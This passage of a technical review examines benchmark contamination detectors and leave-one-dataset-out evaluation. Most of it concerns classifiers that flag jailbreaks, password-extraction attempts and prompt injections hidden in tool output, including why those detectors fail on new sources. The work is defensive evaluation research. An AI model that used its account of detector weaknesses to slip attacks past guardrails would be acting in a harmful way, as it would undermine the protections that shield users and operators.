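Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, do this with a test called CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context). The auditor takes an item $x$ from the dataset and measures the average log-probability that the model assigns to its tokens. The auditor then puts another random item from the same dataset in front of $x$ and measures the tokens of $x$ again, ignoring the first ten, where the switch between texts could distort the result. The difference is

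$$\Delta(x) = \text{log-probability with the extra item} - \text{log-probability without it}$$

and the score for a dataset of $N$ items is the share for which the extra item made the model less confident:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\Delta(x_i) < 0\right]$$

If the dataset is new to the model, an extra item usually helps because it shows the format and vocabulary. If the model trained on the dataset, it has already learned these, and the extra item may interfere with a memorised sequence. If confidence falls on 170 of 200 items, the score is 85%, which is above the 80% that Zawalski and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%, for instance because their items had little in common. The team therefore recommends comparing several models on the same dataset.

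On models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, meaning that a randomly chosen seen dataset had a 99.9% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. This test was fairly easy because the two groups differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The seen datasets included parts of large general corpora, while the unseen ones were recent benchmarks, news and websites. The fine-tuning experiments are more convincing, because the score consistently rose above 90% after the team fine-tuned a model on a dataset, including datasets it had not seen before.

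However, fine-tuning on MMLU questions also produced high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions that the model had not trained on. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of data, and Zawalski and colleagues state that a high score does not prove that the dataset was in the training corpus. The score may help an auditor judge whether a benchmark is out-of-distribution for a model, but determining whether the test items leaked requires other evidence.

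### Expected and actual scores

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect and doesn't use token probabilities. A model is contaminated if its score on a benchmark is higher than its score on a similar benchmark would predict, whether the cause was leaked items or a developer who kept choosing the version of the model with the best score.

The auditor needs a reference benchmark, which can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new items in the same style, or a different test of the same skill. The auditor also needs a group of reference models, of which the study used 20. Their scores on both benchmarks give a curve $H$ that converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original. For a suspect model $M$, the estimated inflation is

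$$\delta = S_{\text{original}}(M) - H\left(S_{\text{reference}}(M)\right)$$

In the paper's illustration, two models score 72% on the original benchmark. One scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Reference models with that score would be expected to get 37% on the original, so $\delta$ is 35 points. For the other model, $\delta$ is about 4 points, which is within the 5-point margin of error, so there is no sign of inflation. The auditor finds the margin by repeating the calculation on many random resamples of the models and test items.

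Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models they had fine-tuned on benchmark items or on rewordings of them. When the reference was a set of new items in the same style, the method detected 60 of the 61. When the reference was a set of reworded items, it detected 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording. Every model was contaminated, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model. The significance threshold is meant to keep that rate at 5%.

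That depends on choosing a suitable reference benchmark. When the team compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the small language model Phi-2's GSM8K score seemed inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the format was responsible, because a model can write out its reasoning on GSM8K but has to answer MathQA with a single token. If most of the reference models have also trained on the benchmark, the curve already contains the inflation and $\delta$ will be too small.

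ConStat would also help auditors interpret RTEB results better. An auditor could fit a curve to the public and private scores of many encoders and look for those that do better on the public datasets than their private results predict, instead of treating any drop on the private datasets as a warning.

### How often the detectors are right

Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other tests on 25 language models under more realistic conditions. They mostly asked whether a model had trained on a particular split of a dataset. The other two tests look for signs of training in token probabilities. LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with unseen items from the same source. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, designed for auditors who have no unseen items, trains a language model on part of the dataset and uses it to write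 synthetic substitutes.

Adding up the results in the study's tables, with inconclusive answers counted as errors, gives:

| Test | Correct | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 (73%) | Ordinary differences between two splits can look like signs of training |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 (53%) | A benchmark contains too little text to produce convincing synthetic items |
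| CoDeC | 71 of 144 (49%) | Training and test splits get similar scores |
| Total | 201 of 335 (60%) | |

The overall success rate of 60% is poor. In at least 214 of the 335 cases (64%), the model had not trained on the data, so an auditor who always answered "not trained" would have been right more often, though that auditor would never find a leak.

LLM Dataset Inference did best, but it still made mistakes. It wrongly indicated that three sizes of the OLMo 2 model had been trained on the training splits of MMLU and DROP. Zarzecki and colleagues think that the training and test splits of these benchmarks differ in difficulty or style, and that the method detected this difference. It also missed the training split of the medical benchmark MedQA in all seven medical models that had been trained on it.

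The problem with Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was mostly a lack of data. With 2,000 documents per dataset, a simple classifier could easily tell the synthetic texts from the real ones, and the test was correct in 12 of 32 cases. With synthetic texts from a generator trained on nearly the full corpora, the test was correct in 23 cases. A benchmark of a few thousand short questions cannot supply that much text.

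The count is a harsh measure of CoDeC, because its developers never presented it as a way to tell two splits apart. In the experiments on the Pile, a large public training corpus, all 16 of CoDeC's errors were high scores for the test portion of a source whose training portion the model had seen. Its developers say the score should be high in such cases. But an auditor who took those scores as evidence of leaked test items would have been wrong in all 16 cases.

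*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that most existing detection methods can fall to near chance on reasoning models that have trained on the benchmark. When that happens, a negative result is hardly evidence that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, adds that all these methods detect past contamination and can't certify that a model will remain uncontaminated. It recommends that an audit report include an analysis of false positives and the time between the benchmark's release and the model's training data cutoff. If a developer gives a credible cutoff date and the test items were written after it, the dates are better evidence than any of the statistical tests. The dates don't help if the designers built the items from older public texts,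 or if the developer updates the model later.

### What carries over to encoders

All of these experiments used language models that generate text. An encoder outputs vectors without token probabilities, so an auditor can't run CoDeC or either form of dataset inference on it directly.

Many recent encoders began as language models, though, and MTEB's metadata has a field for an encoder's base model. If that model is available, the auditor can test it instead. For example, e5-mistral-7b-instruct was adapted from Mistral 7B, whose GSM8K score Dekoninck and colleagues estimated to be inflated by about 8 points. An encoder inherits whatever its base model learned, and a zero-shot score based only on the encoder's own training datasets doesn't account for this. But testing the base model can't detect benchmark items among the question-passage pairs used to fine-tune the encoder, which are the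 more direct route for a leak in a search benchmark.

Dekoninck and colleagues note that ConStat can be applied to any model that can be scored on a benchmark, since it needs only the scores. To use it on an encoder, an auditor could reword a search benchmark, run both versions on twenty or so other encoders, and fit a curve that predicts the original score from the reworded one. If encoders that score 50 on the reworded version typically score 55 on the original, a suspect encoder that scores 50 on the reworded version and 63 on the original has an unexplained advantage of 8 points. The auditor should reword the documents as well as the queries, since the encoder may have trained on both. An encoder trained on plenty of machine-written text may score unusually well on the reworded items, which would make the inflation look smaller than it is. Frank and Afli raise this problem for their own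 benchmark.

An encoder's vectors can also provide evidence, because the question and passage vectors should be slightly more similar for pairs it trained on than for comparable pairs it has never seen. As with LLM Dataset Inference, the auditor needs unseen pairs from the same source for comparison. A test-only dataset has no second split to provide them, and dividing it in half doesn't help, because if one half leaked, the other probably did too.

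A dataset's designers can prepare for closed training data by publishing a random part of their items and withholding the rest. Suppose they write 2,000 pairs and publish a random 1,000. Later, an encoder gives the published pairs an average cosine similarity of 0.80 and the withheld pairs 0.78, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in both groups. The standard error of the difference is $0.10\sqrt{2/1000}$, or about 0.0045, so the gap of 0.02 is more than four standard errors. Because the split was random, differences in style or difficulty can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and exposure to the published pairs is the likely cause.

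Even if there is no gap, the encoder may have trained on the published pairs without learning much from them, as seems to have happened with the re-rankers that Fröbe and colleagues trained. This matters less for a search benchmark than for a test of memorisation, because an encoder can gain from a leaked pair only by placing the question closer to its passage than to the competing passages. Training can also push the competing passages away, so the auditor should compare the ranks of the correct passages in the two groups as well as their similarities.

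## Holding out whole datasets to test generalisation

A randomly withheld half of a dataset is good for detecting a leak, but it is a poor test of how well an encoder handles data from other sources, because items from one source share a format, a style and the labelling habits of the people who made them. A spam filter trained on one company's email might learn that messages with the company's footer are harmless. This would raise its score on any test split from the same mailboxes, even if the data contain no duplicates.

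To test generalisation to new sources, developers can keep a whole dataset out of training and test on that.

### Splitting by item or by source

Ordinary cross-validation splits the data by item. The developer pools all the datasets, shuffles the items and divides them into equal parts, called folds. They train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test fold. No model trains on its own test items, but each trains on many other items from the same datasets.

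Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) splits the data by source. If the datasets are $\mathcal{D} = \{D_1, \dots, D_K\}$, the result for dataset $D_i$ is

$$\mathrm{LODO}_i = M\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the model trained on every dataset except $D_i$, and $M$ is a measure such as accuracy. With 17 datasets, the developer trains 17 models and tests each one on the dataset missing from its training data.

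### Detecting malicious prompts from a new dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied LODO to classifiers that label prompts as malicious or benign. The data came from 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections hidden in emails or in the output of software tools. Two of the datasets use the same password task, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out.

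The classifiers are linear probes. A language model processes the prompt, and the probe takes as input the model's internal activations at the last token of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, these activations are a vector of 4,096 numbers. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Training changes only the probe's weights, so the language model is a fixed encoder.

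The main measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

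The rounded scores for the smallest model give a gap of 16.9. For Llama, the probe ranks about 0.4% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order under cross-validation and 8.8% under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, about 22 times as many.

This did not show up on the official test splits, which six of the datasets have. The AUC on those splits was 0.997. On the jayavibhav dataset, for example, the probe classified 94.5% of the test split correctly after training on the rest of the dataset. When Fomin held out the whole dataset, accuracy was 69.1%. Guessing would get about 50%, since half of the prompts are malicious. Holding out another dataset, SafeGuard, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

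Part of the fall in AUC could come from how Fomin computed it. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so AUC can't be computed for them individually. Fomin therefore pooled the scores from all the held-out datasets. But each dataset was scored by a different probe, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.3 from another.

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, repeated the protocol with 29 datasets and 168,440 prompts. For the seven datasets with both kinds of prompt, they computed the average AUC within each dataset and the AUC for the pooled prompts. The within-dataset average was 0.814 for a linear probe and 0.844 for a small neural network, while the pooled AUCs were 0.796 and 0.747. Mismatched scores between datasets can therefore lower the pooled AUC substantially for some classifiers, but even the best within-dataset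 average, 0.918, was well below the 0.998 that the linear probe reached under cross-validation.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A classifier can do well under cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset, and it was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's final-layer activations. Accuracy was 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them inactive, that are easier for people to interpret. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

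Datasets with only one class make this shortcut easy, because anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. Every prompt in Mosscap, a set of password-extraction attempts, comes with the same instruction to keep the password "LIGHTHOUSE" secret. A probe that recognises this instruction can label all of Mosscap correctly without learning what an extraction attempt looks like. Single-class datasets supply 61% of the prompts in the collection.

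Given the dataset sizes, this shortcut alone could produce an AUC of about 0.97. Suppose a classifier scores each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset. Every Mosscap prompt would score 1, every email from the benign Enron collection 0, and every prompt in jayavibhav about 0.5. Under LODO, this classifier would be useless because it would have no share to look up for a new dataset.

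That calculation shows what a probe could gain from the shortcut, not what Fomin's probes learned. To investigate the latter, Fomin checked how much each sparse-autoencoder feature's weight in the classifier depends on individual datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $D_i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

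A retention near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the feature's weight. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, which Fomin counts as a dataset shortcut. On Gemma the share was 44%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama the share ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

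Deleting the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The gap remains, at 12.5 points of accuracy, when Fomin averages over five of the six mixed datasets, excluding the one that is 95% malicious. This doesn't rule out the shortcut either, since the probes tested on those datasets could have learned it from the single-class datasets in their training data.

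A probe may score well on a held-out dataset by flagging its format. In InjecAgent, attackers hide instructions in the output of a software tool. Fomin's Llama probe caught 98.9% of these attacks with the dataset held out. But none of the benign sources in the collection consists of tool use, so the test could not show whether the probe would also flag harmless tool calls.

David and colleagues added two datasets of harmless tool use. When they held out each dataset in turn, their linear probe detected every InjecAgent attack, but it also flagged 99.6% of the harmless prompts in one of the new datasets and 92.7% in the other. The probe was probably reacting to the format. A high score on a malicious-only dataset is weak evidence by itself, because a classifier that flags everything gets 100%.

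*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) scores each set of attacks against a shared pool of benign prompts, so every set gets its own AUC. But if the benign pool consists of ordinary chat and the attacks involve tools, a probe can still separate the two by format.

Fomin tried seven standard ways to remove the shortcut, and none came close to closing the gap. Giving more weight to small datasets or rare attack categories lowered LODO accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points. Balancing the two classes made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the original probe already balanced them. Adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information that identifies the dataset, added 0.4 points, but its effect on individual datasets was unstable. Deleting the shortcut features on Gemma added 0.7 points.

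Before training the probe, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset. This lowered leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) accuracy by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

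Fomin concludes that some of the information that identifies a dataset also identifies an attack. That makes sense for InjecAgent, where an instruction inside a tool's output is typical of the dataset and is also what makes the prompt an attack. Removing everything typical of a dataset will therefore remove some of the evidence a detector needs.

### AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench contains 520 direct requests for harmful content, and HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, some with added context. When each dataset was held out in turn, Fomin's Llama probe recognised 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. But when AdvBench was held out, HarmBench was still in the training data, and the model's activations for the two datasets lie close together.

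Leave-one-category-out holds out all the datasets of one kind together. The table compares the accuracy of the Llama probe under the two protocols, in per cent:

| Category | One dataset held out | Whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| Jailbreaks (two datasets) | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| Indirect injections (three datasets) | 62.3 | 61.6 |
| Benign prompts (five datasets) | 94.2 | 90.5 |

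Accuracy on harmful requests fell by 26.5 points when both datasets were missing. (The 71.1% doesn't quite match the separate results for AdvBench and HarmBench, which average 69.9% over all 920 prompts, so it may come from a slightly different run.)

For AdvBench, the two protocols differ only in whether the 400 HarmBench prompts remain in the training data, of which they make up less than 0.4%. If the table's figures count every prompt equally, 44.6% is about 410 correct answers out of 920. Even if all 410 were on AdvBench, accuracy there would have fallen from 90.8% to 79%. If accuracy on HarmBench stayed at 42.8%, accuracy on AdvBench would have fallen to 46%.

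The probe's 90.8% on AdvBench is therefore a legitimate result for a dataset it never trained on, but much of it depends on a similar dataset in the training data. The score estimates how well the probe would handle another collection of direct harmful requests. The 44.6% is a better guide to how the probe would handle a kind of attack missing from the training data. Similarly, the CLIP models trained without the sketches nearest to a test set still had millions of other drawings in their training data.

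Training on related datasets doesn't always improve results on a held-out one. HarmBench was hard to recognise even with AdvBench in the training data, and accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also held out the two other datasets of indirect injections. Categories are also partly a matter of judgement. Fomin classes one dataset of multilingual attacks as jailbreaks, while David and colleagues class it as prompt injections. A developer who doesn't trust the categories could also remove the training dataset closest to each held-out one and report the scores with and without it.

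### Copies shared between datasets

A held-out dataset can still share items with the others. Fomin looked for prompts that occur in more than one dataset and found that 10.5% were exact duplicates. All of them were benign prompts, such as common instructions and email headers, shared between the benign-only datasets. If the 10.5% is a share of the whole collection, it is about 11,000 prompts, more than a quarter of those in the benign-only datasets.

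Suppose that Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, shares a prompt with another benign dataset. When the developer holds out Dolly, the copy stays in the training data with its correct label. LODO scores on the benign datasets may therefore be slightly too high. Fomin points out that removing the copies would, if anything, widen the gap with cross-validation. LODO prevents leakage from copies within one dataset, but not from copies in two datasets when only one is held out, so the paper's claim that LODO eliminates the leakage that cross-validation permits is too broad.

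No malicious prompt had a duplicate in another dataset, so copied prompts can't explain why HarmBench helps with AdvBench. It probably helps because the two datasets contain the same kind of request. Developers need to run both checks, because a search for matching items would not have flagged this pair, and a LODO test alone would have missed the benign copies.

### Heart recordings, faces and tumours

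Medical researchers have the same problem when a hospital wants to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores on held-out sources predict performance at a new one in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*. They trained four types of model to recognise diagnoses using 103,438 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources.

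The team set one source aside and estimated performance from the other four, using both ordinary cross-validation and leave-source-out, the medical equivalent of LODO. They then trained a final model on all four and tested it on the fifth source. Repeating this for every source gave five errors for each method. The table shows the average error in AUC, where a positive number means the estimate was too high:

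| Model | Ordinary cross-validation | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network | +0.126 | +0.001 |
| Transformer | +0.062 | −0.022 |
| Logistic regression | +0.180 | +0.008 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.088 | −0.005 |

Ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic for every model. Leave-source-out was about right on average, but its individual estimates varied more. For the residual network, its errors had a standard deviation of 0.081, compared with 0.061 for ordinary cross-validation. With five sources, the standard error of the average is $0.081/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.036, so leave-source-out could still be biased by a few points in either direction.

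The sources were also easy to tell apart. A classifier identified a recording's source with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source.

Leaving out whole datasets can help developers choose a model as well as test it. *A generalizable 29-mRNA neural-network classifier for acute bacterial and viral infections* describes a classifier developed with data from 18 studies. The team compared two ways of choosing settings, ordinary cross-validation and leaving out one study at a time, and tested the chosen models on further studies. Leaving out one study at a time gave more accurate performance estimates and, in most cases, better models.

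**Thresholds transfer worse than rankings.** A detector usually needs a threshold to turn its ranking into decisions, and a threshold that suits one source may fail on another. *Exploratory integrative machine learning analysis of miRNA datasets* reports an extreme case with tissue samples from patients with oral cancer and healthy controls. On the largest dataset, the classifier ranked samples fairly well, with a held-out AUC of 0.81, but it detected only 15% of the cancers because the rest scored below the threshold.

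That dataset also supplied 84% of the cancer samples, so holding it out left only 84 samples to train on. LODO can underestimate the final model's performance in this way, because the final model trains on every dataset while each tested model trains without one of them. Leinonen and colleagues warn that this can make the results pessimistic when there are only two or three sources.

In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference in software that recognises facial movements. They held out each of five video datasets in turn and kept the threshold at 0.5. For raised cheeks in a dataset of patients in pain, AUC was 0.837 but F1 was 0.419. The movement is much rarer in that dataset than in some of the others, which lowers F1 even when the ranking is good.

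The malicious-prompt probes have the same weakness. Fomin found that the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Developers should therefore report both the AUC and the result at a threshold chosen without the held-out dataset. Choosing a new threshold for each held-out dataset would use its labels and make the detector look easier to deploy than it is.

### What a LODO score leaves open

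LODO results depend on which datasets the developers include, as Hinduja and colleagues note about their own study. Two of their five datasets, BP4D and BP4D+, come from overlapping research teams. Average F1 over the same 12 facial movements was 0.61 and 0.57 when these two were held out in turn, but 0.33 when a third dataset was held out. The movements are also rarer in the third dataset, so the relationship between BP4D and BP4D+ may explain only part of the difference.

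Adding datasets can change a score in either direction. A linear probe on the same layer of Llama labelled 98.0% of the held-out OpenOrca prompts correctly in Fomin's study of 18 datasets, but only 60.9% in David and colleagues' later study of 29. All of these prompts are benign, so the probe with more varied training data raised far more false alarms. The training settings also differed a little. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the probe's general accuracy on ordinary chat.

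LODO won't detect a shortcut that many datasets share. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) examined question-answering models and found that their training datasets share many shortcuts with the datasets used as out-of-distribution tests. If questions in every dataset can often be answered by picking the phrase nearest to a matching keyword, a model that does only this will score well on each held-out test. A drop in score from cross-validation to LODO reveals reliance on features specific to one source, but a small drop doesn't prove that the model understands the task.

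LODO also doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt. The prompts in a held-out dataset are fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting a prompt until it gets past the classifier. Fomin recommends separate adversarial tests for this.

A dataset is held out only from the parts of a system that the developer rebuilds without it. Fomin trained new probes for each held-out dataset but used the same language models. Those models' pretraining data may have included AdvBench or Dolly, so the results show how the probes generalise but don't establish that the test prompts were new to the encoder.

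A system with a retrieval store needs an extra step. To run LODO on the jailbreak filter of Alanova and colleagues, for example, a developer would have to delete the held-out dataset's entries from the codebook and choose the threshold using other datasets. If the encoder was also fine-tuned on that dataset, the developer would have to fine-tune it again without the dataset. Deleting entries takes seconds, but fine-tuning an encoder 17 times may cost too much, and only the company that owns a closed encoder can do so. A developer who can't retrain the encoder can still run LODO on the store and the classifier, and report that the encoder was not retrained.

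## What may be claimed for a dataset without a training split

Holding out a dataset takes work, even if the dataset has no training split. People can still train on such a dataset, so the missing split doesn't by itself make the test out-of-distribution.

A missing training split rules out only training on the dataset's official training examples. Someone may have copied the test items into the training data or the retrieval store. The system may have trained on a sibling dataset, one built from the same source. The encoder's pretraining data may also include the web pages that the designers used to write the items. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative leakage and point out that keeping a test set private doesn't prevent it. In their example, a private genomics benchmark is built from published case reports, which ordinary web crawls already contain.

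Whether a dataset is out-of-distribution also depends on the system. Alanova and colleagues use JailbreakBench as one of the test sets for their jailbreak filter, and three recent papers each treat it differently. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes it in the in-distribution pool. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) mixes it into the training data in one experiment and holds it out in another. *GuardNet* (2026) describes the JailbreakBench prompts as previously unseen by every classifier in a comparison that includes four large language models. That is hard to establish for a public benchmark, since large language models train on much of the web.

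### Granite Guardian and its sources

In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) present two IBM models that flag harmful prompts and responses. They write that their benchmarks "prioritize out-of-distribution and public datasets". At least three of these benchmarks (Aegis, ToxicChat and BeaverTails) have training splits, so the out-of-distribution claim would have to rest on the models' training data being different from the benchmarks, not on missing splits.

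For part of that data, the team took about 8,000 opening prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations from Anthropic, and paired them with new responses. HH-RLHF also supplied the Aegis test prompts and some of those in BeaverTails, and SafeRLHF reuses prompts from BeaverTails. The table compares the larger Granite Guardian model with the best of seven competing models on each benchmark:

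| Benchmark | Prompts from HH-RLHF | AUC, Granite Guardian 8B | AUC, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Yes | 0.924 | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | Some | 0.895 | 0.831 |
| SafeRLHF | Some, through BeaverTails | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| ToxicChat | No | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| OpenAI Moderation | No | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| XSTest, harmful responses | No | 0.979 | 0.994 |
| XSTest, refusals | No | 0.786 | 0.866 |
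| XSTest, compliance | No | 0.919 | 0.959 |

Granite Guardian beats every competitor on the three benchmarks that share a source with its training data, and on none of the others. We would expect this pattern if the shared source helped, but eight results, three of them from XSTest, can't prove it. The comparison also doesn't account for train-test overlap in the competitors, so they may have been trained on some of the benchmarks too.

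Related training data didn't always put Granite Guardian ahead. XSTest tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The team used XSTest's ten categories to generate similar training prompts, but Granite Guardian still trailed on all three XSTest results.

Individual test prompts may also have leaked into the training data. The paper's main text does not describe a search for them, and two teams that sample from the same pool will pick some of the same prompts by chance. If the pool had 40,000 distinct opening prompts and both teams sampled at random, the 8,000 training prompts would include, on average, a fifth of the 359 Aegis test prompts, or about 72.

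### Labelling only the models one has trained

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) use the OOD label more carefully in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a later comparison from IBM. They tested 15 guardrails, which are filters that protect a language model from harmful prompts. They trained some of the guardrails on 18 datasets and kept nine other datasets for the OOD test. They state that the distinction between in-distribution and OOD data applies only to the guardrails they trained, because they don't control what the others were trained on.

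The results support this restriction. The false-positive rates below (the share of harmless prompts that a guardrail flags) are calculated from the published precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Guardrail | Trained by the team | Recall, in-distribution set | Recall, OOD set | False positives, in-distribution set | False positives, OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | 91.7 | 74.7 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
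| DeBERTa | Yes | 96.3 | 91.0 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Granite Guardian | No | 91.6 | 94.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| Protect AI | No | 21.7 | 55.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

DeBERTa's false-positive rate is about seven times higher on the OOD set, probably only partly because it fails to generalise to new prompts. The harmless prompts in that set are probably also harder to classify, since Granite Guardian's rate nearly triples too, and IBM trained it independently of the team's split. Protect AI's recall more than doubles on the OOD set, so the attacks there may be easier for that guardrail to detect, or it may have trained on some of them.

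F1 would be misleading here because attacks make up 16% of the in-distribution set but 3.5% of the OOD set. DeBERTa's F1 falls from 0.970 to 0.672. Even if its recall and false-positive rate had stayed the same, the smaller share of attacks would have lowered its F1 to 0.927.

Zizzo and colleagues also removed duplicates within and across datasets, but reworded versions of the same jailbreak may remain in both the training data and the OOD set, because popular jailbreaks circulate in many versions. The sources may also be related, since the training data include jailbreaks posted on Reddit, Discord and various websites, and the OOD set includes prompts from jailbreakchat.com, a site for sharing jailbreaks.

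### New sources and paraphrased ones

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) distinguishes between a source that is wholly absent from the training data and sources that are present only as paraphrases. It tests prompt-injection detectors on harmless prompts about security, which a detector can easily mistake for attacks. Of these prompts, 872 come from three public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contributed nothing to the harmless training data, while OpenAssistant and Dolly contributed only prompts that a language model had rewritten.

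| Source | Status in training | Test prompts | False positives, DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Absent | 664 | 37.0% |
| OpenAssistant | Paraphrases | 140 | 18.3% |
| Dolly | Paraphrases | 68 | 4.7% |

The detector does worst on the absent source, but familiarity can't fully explain the differences between sources. OpenAssistant and Dolly have the same status in training, yet OpenAssistant's false-positive rate is 13.6 points higher, even though it contributed more than twice as many harmless prompts to the benchmark's main data.

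The form of a prompt matters more. The detector wrongly flagged 59.1% of the prompts that contained an explicit instruction, such as "pretend to be", and 24.7% of the rest. After controlling for this, Shire and Kim found that the source still had an effect, though a smaller one. They acknowledge that the direct test would be to retrain with each source left out in turn, which they haven't done.

They also report that no test prompt is identical to a training prompt. For OpenAssistant and Dolly, this is weak evidence that the test prompts are new. Every harmless training prompt was a paraphrase, so a search for identical text would probably find nothing even if some of them were paraphrased from test prompts. Such pairs could partly explain the low rate on Dolly.

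### Splitting the dataset oneself

A developer who wants training examples can divide a test-only dataset, as Chen and colleagues did with I2P++. The dataset then has a training split, and the remaining items are in-distribution for any system that used that split, because both come from the same source. Zizzo and colleagues divided XSTest's 450 prompts 80–20 and correctly counted the result as in-distribution.

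Majhi and colleagues measured how much the splitting method affects classifier scores. They pooled nine public jailbreak datasets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and removed duplicates, leaving 43,523 prompts. When they split the prompts at random, the best of their simple classifiers, which rely mainly on word and character frequencies, scored within one F1 point of a fine-tuned language model. They then trained on four datasets and tested on the other five. The simple classifiers all scored below 0.43 F1 and confidently labelled 72% of the attacks as harmless.

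An F1 of 0.43 is especially low for the second test, because 97% of its prompts are attacks and a filter that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.985. The drop probably overstates the effect of a new source alone, since the attacks in the five held-out datasets also differ in structure from those in the training data.

Random splits can also separate versions of the same item. The in-distribution data of Zizzo and colleagues include AdvBench's harmful requests in three forms: as written, with a string of characters added by an attack called GCG, and as altered by another attack, AutoDAN. The texts differ, so removing duplicates doesn't match them up. About 64% of each dataset went into training, after the team set aside 20% for testing and a fifth of the rest for validation. If they split the three datasets independently, the chance that a request in the test set was also in the training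 set in at least one other form is

$$1 - (1 - 0.64)^2 \approx 0.87$$

An experiment by Shire and Kim shows that an in-distribution gain may transfer very little. Their test includes public prompts and 600 harmless prompts that people wrote for the benchmark. They added 419 prompts similar to those 600 to the training data, none of them in the test, and retrained DeBERTa. False positives fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. A developer who had written all the test prompts and trained on some of them would have concluded that retraining had fixed the false positives.

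### Tuning on the test items

Most datasets without a training split have no validation split either, so the test items may be the dataset's only examples for choosing a threshold, a prompt or the number of neighbours. If a developer uses them for this, the score will tend to be too high. Searching the training data or the store can't detect this selection leakage, because it doesn't add test items to either.

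*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) counts an example as validation data if it helps decide any aspect of the method, including prompts and model architecture. The paper also warns against reusing settings that earlier work tuned on the same benchmark. For example, a developer who copies a published similarity threshold that was chosen using JailbreakBench has indirectly tuned on that benchmark.

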